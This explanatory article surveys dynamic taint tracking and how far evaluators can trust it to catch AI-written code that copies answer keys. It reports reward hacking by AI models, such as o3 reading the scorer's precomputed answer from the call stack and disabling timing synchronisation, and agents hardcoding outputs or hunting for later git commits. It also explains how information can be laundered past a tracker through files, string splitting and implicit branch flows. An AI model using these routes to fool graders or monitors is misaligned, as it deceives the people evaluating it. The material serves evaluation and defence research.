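# Data laundering against dynamic taint tracking, and how far to trust taint-based detection of cheating by AI-written code

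## Taint tracking and the cheating it is meant to catch

Dynamic taint tracking, also known as dynamic taint analysis, is a computer security technique for following chosen data through a program as it runs. A tracker labels the data where it enters the program, passes the label on to whatever the program computes from that data, and reports when labelled data reaches a place it should not. Security researchers used it to stop intruders from taking over servers, and later to catch phone apps that sent private data to advertisers. An evaluator of AI systems might use it to find out whether code that an AI model wrote worked out its answer or copied it.

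When a language model writes code for a test or during training, a *grader* scores the submission. The grader is usually a program, sometimes another model, and it tends to need an *answer key*, which may contain expected outputs, hidden tests or a reference solution. The submission runs in an *evaluation sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what the code can access. If the code can open the answer key from inside the sandbox, it can copy the answers and get full marks. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Reward hacking takes other forms, such as overwriting the tests, but taint tracking is relevant only to those in which information passes from the answer key into the submission.

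### A stored answer, line by line

Suppose the task is to count the prime numbers below 50,000. The right answer is 5,133, and a legitimate solution would compute it by testing numbers for divisors. The program in the table instead opens expected.txt, a file the grader left in the sandbox, and submits its contents. The evaluator has declared that file a *source*, which means the tracker marks data read from it, and has chosen KEY as the *label* for that mark.

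| Line | Statement | Value after the line | Label after the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | limit = 50000 | limit is 50000 | none |
| 2 | stored = read("expected.txt") | stored is the text "5133" | KEY |
| 3 | count = number(stored) | count is 5133 | KEY |
| 4 | result = "Primes below " + limit + ": " + count | result is "Primes below 50000: 5133" | KEY |
| 5 | submit(result) | the text leaves the program | KEY reaches the sink: alarm |

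Line 1 produces no label, since a constant in the program's own text comes from no source. Line 2 reads from the source, so its result carries KEY. What happens in lines 3 and 4 depends on the *propagation rules*, which settle when the result of an operation receives the labels of its inputs. The usual rule is a union. If a program computes a from b and c, then

labels(a) = labels(b) ∪ labels(c).

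In line 4 the limit contributes the empty set and the count contributes {KEY}, so the whole sentence is labelled KEY, although most of its characters do not depend on the file. Line 5 is the *sink*, where the tracker checks arriving data for labels.

In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley formalize the same bookkeeping by replacing every value v in a small programming language with a pair ⟨v, t⟩, where t records whether v carries a label. Their example program doubles a number from outside, adds 5, and jumps to the instruction at the resulting address. With an input of 20, the program computes 40 and then 45, both labelled, and halts at the jump because the rules forbid jumping to an address computed from outside input. They call these rules a *taint policy*, which sets where labels originate, how they spread, and what the tracker checks.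 Changing the policy lets the same machinery do a different job, so a method for guarding servers might also track the use of an answer key.

Taint tracking appeals to an evaluator because it can distinguish the cheating program in the table from the honest one. Both submit the same sentence, so comparing their output with the answer key cannot separate them. They differ only in where the number came from, which the label records. The honest program's 5,133 reaches the sink without a label, so the tracker returns a *clean verdict*, a report that no labelled data reached a sink.

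The table shows only *explicit flow*, in which the program passes information along by assigning a value or computing with it. If every step is an explicit flow that the propagation rules cover, the label will still be there at the end, even if the program reformats the stored answer, scales it or inserts it into a longer text. *Laundering* means getting the information from source to sink without the label.

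### One run against all possible runs

The main alternative is static analysis, which examines the paths a program could take without running it, whereas a dynamic tracker follows only the path taken in a given run. For example, a variant of the prime counter might do its own arithmetic and open expected.txt only if the arithmetic has taken more than a minute. A static analyser could report that a route from the key to the submission exists. A dynamic tracker would raise an alarm on a slow machine and return a clean verdict on a fast one. The clean verdict would be correct, because that run copied nothing, but it would be little evidence about the next run.

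Schwartz and colleagues count the narrow focus as an advantage, since the analysis has to consider only what actually happened in a single execution. They also say plainly that observing a single run cannot answer questions about a value that depend on what would have happened on the branch the program skipped.

Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *TaintDroid*, had two reasons for preferring dynamic analysis to track private data on Android phones. Many phone applications came without source code, and even when the code was available, what an application did with the data often depended on events and settings at run time. Only the second reason applies well to grading. An evaluator normally has the source code the model wrote, so a static check is at least feasible. But a program can assemble a file name while it runs, or choose its behaviour based on what it finds in the sandbox, and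 in those cases the source code may reveal very little about what the program will do.

### From hostile input to hostile programs

*Dynamic Taint Tracking in Managed Runtimes* (Livshits, 2012), a survey of the field, traces data tainting to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning and runtime tainting, "arguably", to Perl's taint mode. Much of the security work that followed dealt with attackers who send hostile input to well-intentioned but flawed programs.

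Newsome and Song built TaintCheck, described in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*, to defend against internet worms such as CodeRed and Slammer, which could take over hundreds of thousands of machines within hours or even minutes. Such worms exploit programming errors such as buffer overruns, in which input too long for the space set aside for it spills into neighbouring memory and may replace the address at which the program is due to continue. Newsome and Song reasoned that to redirect a program, an attacker has to put their own value where a trusted one belongs. TaintCheck therefore labels all data that arrives over the network, passes the labels along whenever the program moves the data or does arithmetic on it, and raises an alarm if the program is about to jump to a labelled address. It also checks the templates that programs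 use to format text, another common point of attack.

Ordinary programs hardly ever jump to an address that came in over the network, so an alarm was good evidence of an attack. Newsome and Song found no false positives when they tested TaintCheck in its default configuration. But their unoptimised prototype slowed servers by a factor of 1.5 to 40.

The most important feature of this setting is that the attacker controls only the data. Somebody else wrote the code that handles the data and had no reason to obscure where a value came from. Propagation rules always have gaps, but this attacker can exploit a gap only if the program already happens to contain code that the rules fail to track.

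According to Livshits, interest in taint tracking between 2005 and 2010 centred on web applications, where hostile text could reach a database or another user's browser. From about 2010 it shifted towards private data leaking out of mobile devices. He calls the two problems duals. The older one involves labelling untrusted data and keeping it away from sensitive operations, while the newer one involves labelling secret data and keeping it from getting out, so the sinks are the points where data leaves the system. Grading belongs with the newer problem, since the answer key is secret and could leak out through a submission.

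The other change was in who wrote the program. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008), in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, noted that researchers who had used these techniques to detect attacks on trusted software were now applying them to malware, both to understand how it behaves and to catch it breaking a policy. They judged taint tracking "quite robust" for protecting benign software but treated its use on untrusted software as a separate question, presumably because a malware author writes every instruction between the source and the sink. If the propagation rules miss the result of any operation, the author can deliberately include that operation.

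### TaintDroid

TaintDroid is a good test of taint tracking on strangers' programs because Enck and colleagues assumed that downloaded applications could not be trusted. Android applications of the time ran inside an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions, and the researchers built the tracker into that interpreter. They gave every variable 32 extra bits, one for each possible label, so the tracker could combine two sets of labels in a single fast operation. The sources included the phone's location, its microphone and camera, the address book, the phone number, and the serial numbers of the handset and the SIM card. The sink was the network.

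Enck and colleagues made TaintDroid's tracking less precise to keep the phone usable. An array or a file has one set of labels for all of its contents, so a single labelled item marks everything that the application later reads from it. TaintDroid does not track data inside compiled code that runs outside the interpreter, but assigns labels to the result afterwards. Enck and colleagues also stopped applications from loading their own compiled libraries, which could have removed labels or corrupted the tracker. Fewer than 5% of the 1,100 popular applications that they surveyed in mid-2010 included such a library, so the restriction affected few of them.

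The March 2014 edition of *TaintDroid*, by Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, gives the fullest count of what the tracker found in its first trial. The researchers ran 30 applications by hand, chosen at random from popular ones with internet access and permission to use location, camera or audio. The applications opened 1,130 network connections. TaintDroid flagged 105, and the researchers confirmed by inspection that all 105 contained private data. In 37 of them the transmission was clearly legitimate, such as sending the phone's position to fetch a map. The other 68, from 20 of the applications, were not what a user would expect. Fifteen applications reported the user's location to advertising servers. Four of these sent it in a binary format, which a simple search of the network traffic for readable coordinates could have missed.

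The 37 legitimate connections matter to anyone who plans to use such a tool on a grader, because the tracker correctly reported that labelled data had reached the sink, yet none of them was misconduct. A person had to judge what each application was supposed to do in order to tell the 37 from the 68. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in the June edition of *TaintDroid* that the tracker may also have missed transmissions, and that this is difficult to check without the applications' source code, so the total of 105 connections is best read as a minimum.

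The slowdown reported for TaintDroid differs between editions of the paper. The 2010 paper gives 14% on a processor-intensive benchmark, and the March 2014 edition repeats that figure, for Android 2.1. The June 2014 edition gives 32%, for Android 2.3. By then Android had added a just-in-time compiler, which speeds up applications by translating their most-used instructions into machine code, so tracking added proportionally more to the running time. With the compiler switched off, the slowdown was 18%. All these figures are much smaller than the 2-fold to 20-fold slowdown that Enck and colleagues cite for tracking at the level of individual machine instructions.

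TaintDroid follows only explicit flows, so an application can evade it by conveying information through implicit flows, that is, through which branch of the program it takes. Enck and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation in 2010, and in March 2014 they wrote that truly malicious applications "can game our system". They also suggested that using implicit flows to avoid a tracker is itself a sign of bad intent, and that static analysis might well detect it.

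The developers of the 30 applications in the trial had little reason to hide anything from a taint tracker in April 2010, because no practical one for phones existed. They sent the data directly, and the taint labels stayed attached to it. The trial is good evidence about programs whose authors take something they should not have and don't try to hide it, but it provides almost no evidence about authors who know of the tracker and write code to evade it.

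AI-written code could resemble either the programs that Newsome and Song set out to protect, whose authors never considered the tracker, or the programs that worried Cavallaro and colleagues, whose authors might be working against it. Like the malware author, a model writing code for a grader produces every instruction between the answer key and the submission, with no outsider feeding hostile data to an honest program. But code that reads the key and prints it, as in the prime-counting example, looks much more like the work of the careless application developer, and a tracker would catch it on the first run. A clean verdict deserves much more trust if the model wrote its code without considering the tracker than if it might have been trying to evade it.

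## Choosing what to mark, what to check and how labels spread

The evaluator in the prime-counting example marked one file and checked one output. A real grader stores its answers in several places and receives results by several routes, so the evaluator has to choose which places to mark and which routes to check. If the evaluator misses one copy of the answers, data from that copy starts out unlabelled and the tracker has no label to propagate.

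### Sources

The obvious source to label is the file of expected answers, but many graders store each test there as a pair, an input and the output it should produce. The submission has to receive the input, and every correct answer depends on it. If the evaluator labels the whole file KEY, the union rule carries KEY from the input into whatever an honest program computes, and every honest run raises an alarm. The label belongs only on the expected outputs, so the evaluator has to attach it after the grader has split the file into fields. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with web requests, where labelling an entire request can blur the distinction between marked and unmarked fields. Marking individual fields at the source avoids this.

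Hidden tests are usually code that the grader runs. Constants in a running program carry no label, so marking the text of a test file should affect only a submission that opens the file and reads it as data, which an honest submission has no reason to do.

Some answers are never stored in a file, so an evaluator who marks only files will miss them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one such case. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scorer would compare the program's output with a known correct answer. The code o3 submitted searched the Python call stack, the interpreter's record of the functions currently running, found the answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. To track an answer like this, the evaluator has to label it as soon as the scorer calculates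 it.

Repository history is the most awkward source to mark. Many coding tasks come from real projects. The agent gets the project as it stood just before somebody fixed a bug (the *base commit*) and has to write its own fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains why the real fix, made in a later commit, may still be on the disk. Resetting a repository to an earlier commit does not delete the later ones. Git, the usual version-control program, keeps them until a clean-up removes them, even when no branch leads to them any more. Git can also compress many stored objects into a single *packfile*, so the history the agent may use and the later fix may share one file, and a label on that file would mark both.

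The evaluator therefore has to define this source by commit, not by file. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a small coding model from Microsoft Research, uses the base commit as the cutoff. It treats reading older commits as ordinary debugging, even when the old code resembles the fix, but counts a later commit that addresses the same issue as a leak. Dates alone do not settle every case. Gui points out that newer history can be present for honest reasons, and treats a routine command that lists the full history as normal engineering practice even if it turns up later commits.

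Removing a source is often simpler than marking it, and is the better choice where possible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting later commits and anything else that might expose the reference solution before training the model. Gui did much the same for 20 tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, and also blocked network access, but nearly every model still looked for the fix. A taint tracker would have correctly reported all of those runs as clean, because there was no answer to label, but the evaluator would have learned nothing about the attempts. Marking is mainly useful for answers that have to be present while the submission runs, such as the reference output that o3's code found.

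### What counts as cheating

A tracker could check a submission's return value, the submitted files, or the record where the grader stores the score. The right choice depends on how the evaluator defines cheating, and researchers disagree on the definition.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested coding agents on programming problems with faulty checkers. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or modified the test files. Simply reading the test files did not count. In the most common hack that the study's judge model identified in submitted code, the agent read the expected outputs in the test file and wrote code that returned them for those particular inputs.

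Kim and colleagues reviewed their model's runs against 17 numbered categories and judged whether each suspicious behaviour was *present*, meaning the agent did it, and *effective*, meaning it could plausibly have changed the score. For hidden tests, the behaviour is present once the agent obtains their contents, and whether it uses them matters only for effectiveness. The standard is stricter for the project's real fix, which the agent must have read through a hidden channel and reflected in the submitted patch.

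Gui sets the threshold earliest, counting it as cheating once the agent accesses information that dates from after the base commit or encodes the answer. Probing the sandbox itself also counts. Reproducing the fix from memory of training data does not count as cheating under this definition.

| Definition | What makes a run count | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Gomez | A hardcoded answer in the submission, or edited test files | The submitted code and the values it returns, and the test files themselves |
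| Kim and colleagues, hidden tests | Obtaining the tests | The read itself |
| Kim and colleagues, the real fix | Reading the fix and reflecting it in the patch | The submitted patch |
| Gui | Reaching for later or answer-bearing information | The read, and failed attempts at one |

The disagreement comes partly from the tasks. Gomez allowed agents to read test files that the instructions told them to run, while the tests in the other two studies were meant to stay hidden. The choice still matters in practice, because if acquisition is the offence, the source is also the sink, and a log of file accesses is enough without any propagation. Such a log needs a narrow definition of the source. Kim and colleagues began with a broad search for suspicious commands and edits, which flagged 546 of 2,499 runs. Review confirmed only 31, and ordinary debugging with Git was one of the main causes of false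 positives.

If the offence is using the answer, the evaluator needs to propagate labels, and whether that works depends on whether the program or the agent copied the answer. If a submission opens the answer file during grading, the evaluator can catch it by checking the label on the returned value, as with the prime counter. The judge in Gomez's study was instructed to count such code as hacking. If an agent reads the file first and then types the answer into its code, a tracker inside the program cannot follow the answer, because it has passed through the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a check for such cases that matches values by content instead of propagating labels.

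A label at the sink also does not show whether the copying was effective. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, describe a program with two memory errors. Outside input influences the size of the faulty write in both, so a tracker labels both sizes alike, but one error always crashes the program while the other lets an attacker overwrite up to 40 bytes with data of their choice. Similarly, a submission that used the answer key only to learn how many lines to print would carry the same KEY label as one that printed the key. A human or model has to judge whether the copying was effective, and those judgements can be inconsistent. Kim and colleagues write that their infrastructure blocked every attempt at reward hacking, yet their appendix presents one run, on an issue in the Django web framework, as a confirmed effective case.

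The score record is a poor place to check for the KEY label. The grader computes the score by comparing the submission with the key, so under the union rule the score would carry KEY after every honest run. The check has to come before that comparison. To detect whether the submission tampered with the score record, an evaluator needs a second label, on data that the submission produces.

Even then, taint tracking would miss some tampering. The code from o3 also disabled the synchronisation step that the scorer needed to measure running time properly, so the measured time was wrong even though no labelled value had gone into it. Simpler protections are available. Gomez compared cryptographic hashes of each test file from before and after the run, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes grading each patch in a separate environment, so that changes a submission made to its own environment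 could not reach the grader.

### How Shar passes labels on

After choosing the sources and sinks, a user needs propagation rules to connect them. Zhang and colleagues built Shar, a tracker for interpreted languages, and Mystra, a small language in which users write the tracker's rules. They developed Shar mainly for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and later adapted it to other systems, including CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

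Shar keeps its labels in a structure alongside the program. It treats everything the program does as an operation that takes arguments and returns a result, and it acts on each operation on entry and again when the result exists. The *shadow stack* holds the labels for operations in progress. When the program calls a function, Shar adds a frame that records each argument's label, and it removes the frame when the function returns.

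The *shadow heap* holds labels for objects that outlast a call. It stores each label under an object's address and a property name, so Shar can mark test.expected without marking test.input. To find a value's label, Shar checks the current frame first and, if it finds none there, checks the shadow heap. It also keeps a graph of where each labelled value came from, so that a user can trace an alarm back to its source.

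Shar can monitor what happens inside a function written in JavaScript or Python, but for native operations, which are compiled code belonging to the interpreter, it can monitor only the inputs and outputs. It handles arithmetic and property access in a fixed way. Someone has to write a rule for most other native operations.

The rule for joining strings gives the result the labels of all its parts. The rule for startsWith, which tests whether one text begins with another, clears the label, because Zhang and colleagues do not regard the true-or-false result as derived from the text's content. This is reasonable for stopping hostile text from reaching a dangerous function, since a single true-or-false value is unlikely to work as a malicious command. It is less suitable for protecting an answer key, because the result reveals something about the key. An evaluator who borrows security rules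 should look for such exceptions.

Some native operations call back into the program. JavaScript's Array.map, for example, applies the programmer's function to every element of a list and returns the results in a new list. The loop is hidden from Shar, but the calls to the function are visible. Mystra therefore has two instructions, *inject* and *extract*. *Inject* passes the elements' label to the function's parameter whenever the native code calls it. *Extract* collects the labels of the values the function returns and puts them on the new list.

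Zhang and colleagues guarantee that every explicit flow they model from a source will reach its sink with its label, provided the rules account for all the explicit dependencies in the opaque operations that a run encounters. They wrote their 303 lines of rules by hand and refined them with tests. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 write rules for 32 kinds of behaviour. The rules handled 19 correctly at first, and 29 after one round of feedback. An evaluator could probably extend coverage quickly this way, but would have to test every new rule.

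### When a value passes through a file

The shadow stack and heap hold labels for running operations and live objects, so they can't label a file on disk. Suppose a program reads the stored answer, saves it in notes.txt and reads it back later, as ordinary programs do with intermediate results. The write copies the characters to disk without their label. The later read creates a new string that has no entry in Shar, so the string is unlabelled by default.

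Mystra lets the user declare a store that outlasts individual operations, and Zhang and colleagues use one to bridge the gap. The store links file paths to labels. One rule acts when the program writes, and another when it reads:

write(path, data): store[path] = labels(data)

read(path): labels(result) = store[path]

| Step | Label by default | Label with the bridge | Entry for notes.txt in the store |
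|---|---|---|---|
| Read "5133" from expected.txt | KEY | KEY | none |
| Write "5133" to notes.txt | lost on disk | saved in the store | KEY |
| Read notes.txt | none | KEY | KEY |
| Submit the text | clean verdict | alarm | KEY |

The alternative, marking everything read from any file, would also mark data unrelated to the answer key. The bridge is more precise, but it works only if the tracker can identify the path of each write. Python programs usually open a file once and then write through the resulting file object, so the write doesn't include the path. Shar lost the label for this reason in one of the four Python applications that Zhang and colleagues tested. This matters for grading because much of the code that models write for tests is Python, including everything in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark where Kim and colleagues looked for reward hacking.

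Tracking data through a database is even harder. Shar followed hostile text into the database of n8n, a platform for automating office workflows, but lost track of it when the platform later retrieved the text and ran it as code. To link the retrieved text to the stored text, the tracker would have to interpret the database queries. An evaluator should therefore list every place where a submission can store something and fetch it later, and either write a bridging rule for each or block access to it.

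### What Shar's results cover

Zhang and colleagues tested Shar on SecBench.js, a collection of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs) in JavaScript packages, each with an exploit that triggers it. Shar detected 471 of the 493 cases in scope (95.5%), including all 167 in which hostile input could determine a file path. Of the 22 misses, 18 involved *prototype pollution*, in which an attacker alters an object from which other objects inherit their properties. In 16 of those 18, the package took a labelled compound value apart and the pieces lost their labels. In the other two, the labelled value only determined where the program wrote, and the program wrote a constant there.

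The first kind of miss should concern anyone who tracks an answer key. Zhang and colleagues identify string splitting as the main cause of missed flows, and a program that reads a file of answers is quite likely to split it into lines. It would be sensible to test how any tracker handles string splitting before relying on it.

In a test for false alarms, Shar raised none when the same exploits ran on 141 packages whose developers had since fixed the flaw. This is good evidence that its alarms depend on the flaw being present, but it doesn't measure how often Shar would interrupt ordinary work. In the n8n test, two of the five alerts were false because the application had merged objects, which spread labels from a user's data onto unrelated metadata.

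Programs in 20 packages took on average 1.85 times as long under Shar as under plain Node.js. An older tracker, NodeMedic-FINE, slowed the same packages by a factor of about 42. But the runs were very short, at about an eighth of a second with Shar on, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not measure long, computation-heavy workloads. A submission that tests 50,000 numbers for divisors is closer to those workloads than to the short runs they measured.

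All of these figures concern vulnerabilities in ordinary packages, which nobody wrote to cheat a grader or to hide where a value came from, so 95.5% is not an estimate of how many cheating submissions Shar would catch. Shar also does not track implicit flows. Zhang and colleagues justify this partly by citing the 36.7-fold overhead of a browser tracker that does. For Python, they tested four applications and report three full detections and one partial detection, far too few to estimate a detection rate.

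### Labels on values, objects or processes

An evaluator also has to decide how much data shares a label. Shar can label each property of an object separately, though it uses one shared entry when it cannot determine which list element holds which value. TaintDroid was coarser and kept one set of labels for a whole array. Some trackers label individual characters, which helps with split strings, but Zhang and colleagues note that this requires changes specific to each language engine. The coarsest trackers keep a single label for an entire process (a running program with its own memory). Once the process reads any marked data, everything it writes afterwards carries the label.

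The table compares three submissions that can read a test record containing an input and its expected output, where only the output is marked.

| What the submission does | Label per value | Label per object | Label per process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the input | Clean verdict, correct | False alarm | False alarm if the process has read the record |
| Copies the expected output directly | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
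| Copies the expected output through a native operation that has no rule | Missed | Missed if the result is a new object | Alarm |

Process labels catch the third submission because they do not depend on rules for individual operations, so the output stays labelled whatever the program does to the data internally. However, the tracker can no longer distinguish an answer from anything else the process produces. If the grader loads the answer key and then runs the submission in the same process, the process is already labelled before the submission starts, and every run raises an alarm.

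Process labels therefore make sense only when the submission runs in its own process and receives only the inputs. It then has no legitimate reason to read the key, so a single read justifies an alarm. Labels on individual values are for when the key and the submission share a process, as they did in the o3 case. This arrangement is harder because the evaluator needs a correct rule for every operation the submission might use.

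## How information moves without its label

If a tracker loses a label when a program splits a string, an evaluator can write a better rule for splitting strings. But even when every rule works as intended, the tracker can lose a label if the program only tests the labelled value to decide which statements run next.

### Control dependence

The simplest example copies one bit. Suppose *secret* is 0 or 1 and carries the label KEY, and := means "becomes":

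if secret = 1 then copy := 1 else copy := 0

In *control dependence*, a program sets a value inside a branch whose condition depends on labelled data. Suppose a program branches on a labelled bit, `secret`, and each branch sets `copy` to the constant that equals `secret`. A constant contributes no label under the union rule, so a tracker that follows only explicit flows leaves `copy` unlabelled, even though it always equals `secret`.

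The remedy goes back to Jeffrey Fenton, whose work in this period includes *Memoryless Subsystems* (1974). Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), describes his Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that labels the *program counter*, the record of which instruction comes next, as well as the data. On entering a branch, the machine saves the program counter's current label and adds the labels of the condition. On leaving, it restores the saved label. A taint tracker can borrow the idea by adding the program counter's labels to every assignment. If a program computes a from b and c, the rule becomes

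labels(a) = labels(b) ∪ labels(c) ∪ labels(program counter).

Now copy receives the label KEY whichever branch runs. The rule also labels a lot of harmless data, a drawback that a later section covers.

### Implicit flow

Even the extended rule acts only when the program assigns something. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give an example in which the program may skip the assignment altogether:

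y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

Here x is the secret, again 0 or 1, and y always ends up equal to x. If x is 0, the program sets y to 0 inside the branch, and the tracker labels y. If x is 1, the program skips the branch and y keeps its initial, unlabelled 1, which reveals x as fully as the 0 would.

Denning and Denning call both cases implicit flow. Cavallaro and colleagues use *control dependence* for an assignment inside a labelled branch, and *implicit flow* for information that arises from how values relate across branches, including branches the program did not take. The distinction is useful here because labelling the program counter deals with control dependence but not with implicit flow.

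A tracker with the extended rule would still raise an alarm on this example for one of the two inputs. With one more variable, it misses both. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010), use this program:

1. public := 1; temp := 0
2. if secret = 1 then temp := 1
3. if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0

| After line | If secret is 1 | If secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
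| 1 | public is 1 and temp is 0, both unlabelled | public is 1 and temp is 0, both unlabelled |
| 2 | temp becomes 1 and receives KEY | the program skips the branch; temp stays 0, unlabelled |
| 3 | the program skips the branch; public stays 1, unlabelled | the condition is unlabelled, so public becomes 0, unlabelled |
| Verdict if public goes to a sink | clean, although public equals secret | clean, although public equals secret |

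The tracking goes wrong in the right-hand column. After line 2, temp is 0 only because secret was not 1, so temp depends on the secret. The tracker has no record of this because the program executed nothing that touched temp. To label temp correctly, the tracker would have to account for what the skipped branch would have done. The same thing happens to public one line later in the left-hand column.

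### Noninterference

To say that a tracker missed something, one needs a definition of dependence that does not refer to labels. The usual one is *noninterference*, which *Stack-based access control and secure information flow* credits to Goguen and Meseguer (1982). Let P(x, k) stand for everything an observer can see when program P runs on public input x and secret k. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every x and for any two secrets k1 and k2,

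P(x, k1) = P(x, k2).

In the prime-counting example, x is the limit of 50,000 and k is the content of expected.txt. If the evaluator replaced the stored 5,133 with 9,999, the honest program would still submit 5,133, but the copying program would submit 9,999 and so violate the equation. The program in the table also violates it, because it outputs 1 for one secret and 0 for the other. The definition depends only on inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the information moved by assignment or by branch.

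*Formalization and Proof of Secrecy Properties* (Volpano, 1999) records a panel discussion in which Martín Abadi gave essentially this definition. He contrasted it with one common in research on cryptographic protocols, under which a process keeps a secret if it never sends the secret openly, or anything from which an attacker could compute it. Abadi objected that the second definition makes little sense for a secret that is just true or false, and that it does not exclude implicit flows. An evaluator who searches submissions for the text of the answer key has a similar problem, because the word "true" in an output is very weak evidence of where it came from.

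Noninterference compares runs, which is why no single run can establish it. Denning and Denning's example has a harmless twin:

y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 1

The twin always leaves y at 1, so it discloses nothing about x. But when x is 1, both programs set y to 1, test x and finish. A tracker that records only these identical steps must classify both programs the same way, although only one leaks the secret. In a passage reproduced in lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023), Schneider made the general point that whether information flows from x to y in one execution depends partly on the values y takes in other possible executions.

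If two runs with the same x and different secrets give different outputs, the program has violated noninterference. Testing by paired runs relies on this. Matching outputs don't prove that the program satisfies noninterference, because some third secret might still change the output.

### What the impossibility results prove

Security theorists distinguish noninterference from *safety* properties, such as "the program never writes to this file". According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, a run violates a safety property at an identifiable point, so a monitor watching the run can intervene just before it. A violation of noninterference has no such point within a single run.

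In *Safety versus Secrecy*, Volpano (1999) applied this difference to monitors for programs in a deterministic language. He defined a safety property as a set of traces, where a trace is the record of one run, and secrecy as a relation between pairs of traces. He concluded that safety properties may have a monitor that is both sound (it lets no violation through) and complete (it never stops a program that complies), but that secrecy has no such monitor.

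Cavallaro and colleagues cite Volpano for the claim that purely dynamic techniques cannot detect implicit flows. Volpano's conclusion is narrower and allows for a monitor that catches every leak but also stops some harmless programs. A monitor that stops every program at its first instruction is a trivial example. Denning and Denning had already reported a related result by Jones and Lipton, that no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure executions of a program. They also showed that even with the full source code, no procedure can decide in general whether a program is secure. Applying such a procedure to a program that changes y only if some other computation halts would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

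Russo and Sabelfeld asked how much a purely run-time monitor must give up. They were concerned with *flow-sensitive* monitors, which allow a variable's label to change as its contents change. Taint trackers work this way, since a variable that held the answer key a moment ago may now hold a harmless constant. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no such monitor can meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not look ahead: instructions that come later in the program do not affect its decisions.
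- It does not look aside: the contents of a skipped branch do not affect its decisions.
- It is sound: it never lets public output depend on the secret, except through whether the program continues to produce output.
- It is permissive: it leaves unchanged the behaviour of any program that a standard static analysis, by Hunt and Sands, would certify as secure.

Their proof uses a close relative of the program in the table. The variables b and l start at 0, both unlabelled, and h is the secret:

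1. if h = 1 then b := 1
2. if b ≠ 1 then l := 1
3. output l

This program outputs 0 when h is 1 and 1 when h is 0. Each of these runs has a harmless counterpart that executes the same steps.

| Secret h | Steps of the leaking program | Harmless program with the same steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets b to 1, skips the assignment to l | the same program without the assignment to l | 0 |
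| 0 | skips the assignment to b, sets l to 1 | the same program without the assignment to b | 1 |

Static analysis certifies both harmless programs, so a permissive monitor has to let them run. If that monitor ignores skipped branches, it must also let the leaking program produce its output, whatever the secret is. That output depends on the secret, so the monitor is not sound.

The theorem assumes a small language with assignments, branches, loops and output, and an observer who sees only public output. Russo and Sabelfeld argue that a richer language would not help the monitor, because it could express the same counterexample. The theorem shows that a designer has to abandon one of the conditions, but not how often real programs leak this way. TaintDroid and Shar abandoned soundness by not tracking implicit flows. Other designers let the monitor inspect skipped branches or stop more harmless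 programs, which brings the drawbacks of stricter tracking. Birgisson, Hedin and Sabelfeld used testing to reduce the number of harmless programs a sound monitor stops, in *Boosting the Permissiveness of Dynamic Information-Flow Tracking by Testing*.

### What a monitor can guarantee by stopping programs

Denning reports that Fenton proved his own machine secure by requiring that labels never change. Suppose y is permanently unlabelled in the program `y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`. The machine refuses any assignment to y inside a branch that depends on x, so when x is 0, y stays at 1. When x is 1, the program doesn't attempt the assignment, and y is again 1. Since y ends at 1 in both cases, it is enough to check only the assignments that the program attempts.

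A monitor may stop the program instead of skipping the forbidden assignment. The example would then output 1 if x is 1 and nothing if x is 0, so an observer who sees no output learns that x is 0. *Termination-insensitive noninterference* permits this leak. It requires any two runs with the same public input to produce the same output for as long as both produce output, but either may stop early. Sabelfeld and Russo, in *From dynamic to static and back*, showed for a simple language that a purely run-time monitor can guarantee this property, as Denning-style static analysis does.

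Their result concerns fixed labels. If labels can change, a monitor can still aim for the guarantee by stopping any program that branches on a variable it labelled inside a labelled branch. In the three-line program with temp, such a monitor would stop the run at line 3 when secret is 1 and let public become 0 when secret is 0. Russo and Sabelfeld believe that existing monitors of this type are sound. These monitors are not permissive, because they would stop at the same place in the harmless version of the program, which has nothing in the branch at line 3.

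This guarantee would be valuable for grading, and it is stronger than its name suggests. If a submission may output only one answer per test, termination-insensitive noninterference implies that, for a given test input, it must give the same answer or none at all, whatever the key contains. It therefore could not copy the key, and an evaluator who gives stopped runs no credit would lose little except the honest submissions among them.

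The guarantee is weaker if the submission can output many things, because the point at which the output stops may depend on the key. Russo and Sabelfeld note that an attacker cannot learn a secret this way in time polynomial in its size, and gains only a negligible advantage in guessing a uniformly random secret from a polynomial amount of output. These limits protect a long random password much better than an answer key. For example, the number of primes below 50,000 must lie between 0 and 50,000, and a computer can work through all 50,001 candidates almost immediately.

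### How much a branch can carry

A single two-way branch conveys at most one bit, because it reveals only which of two paths the program took. Cavallaro and colleagues generalise this to a branch with n alternatives, which can copy log₂ n bits, and note that a program can copy any amount of data by repeating the branch in a loop.

The number of repetitions follows from counting outcomes. A sequence of m branches, each with n alternatives, has at most nᵐ distinct outcomes. To convey any one of N possible values, it needs nᵐ ≥ N, or

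m ≥ log₂ N / log₂ n.

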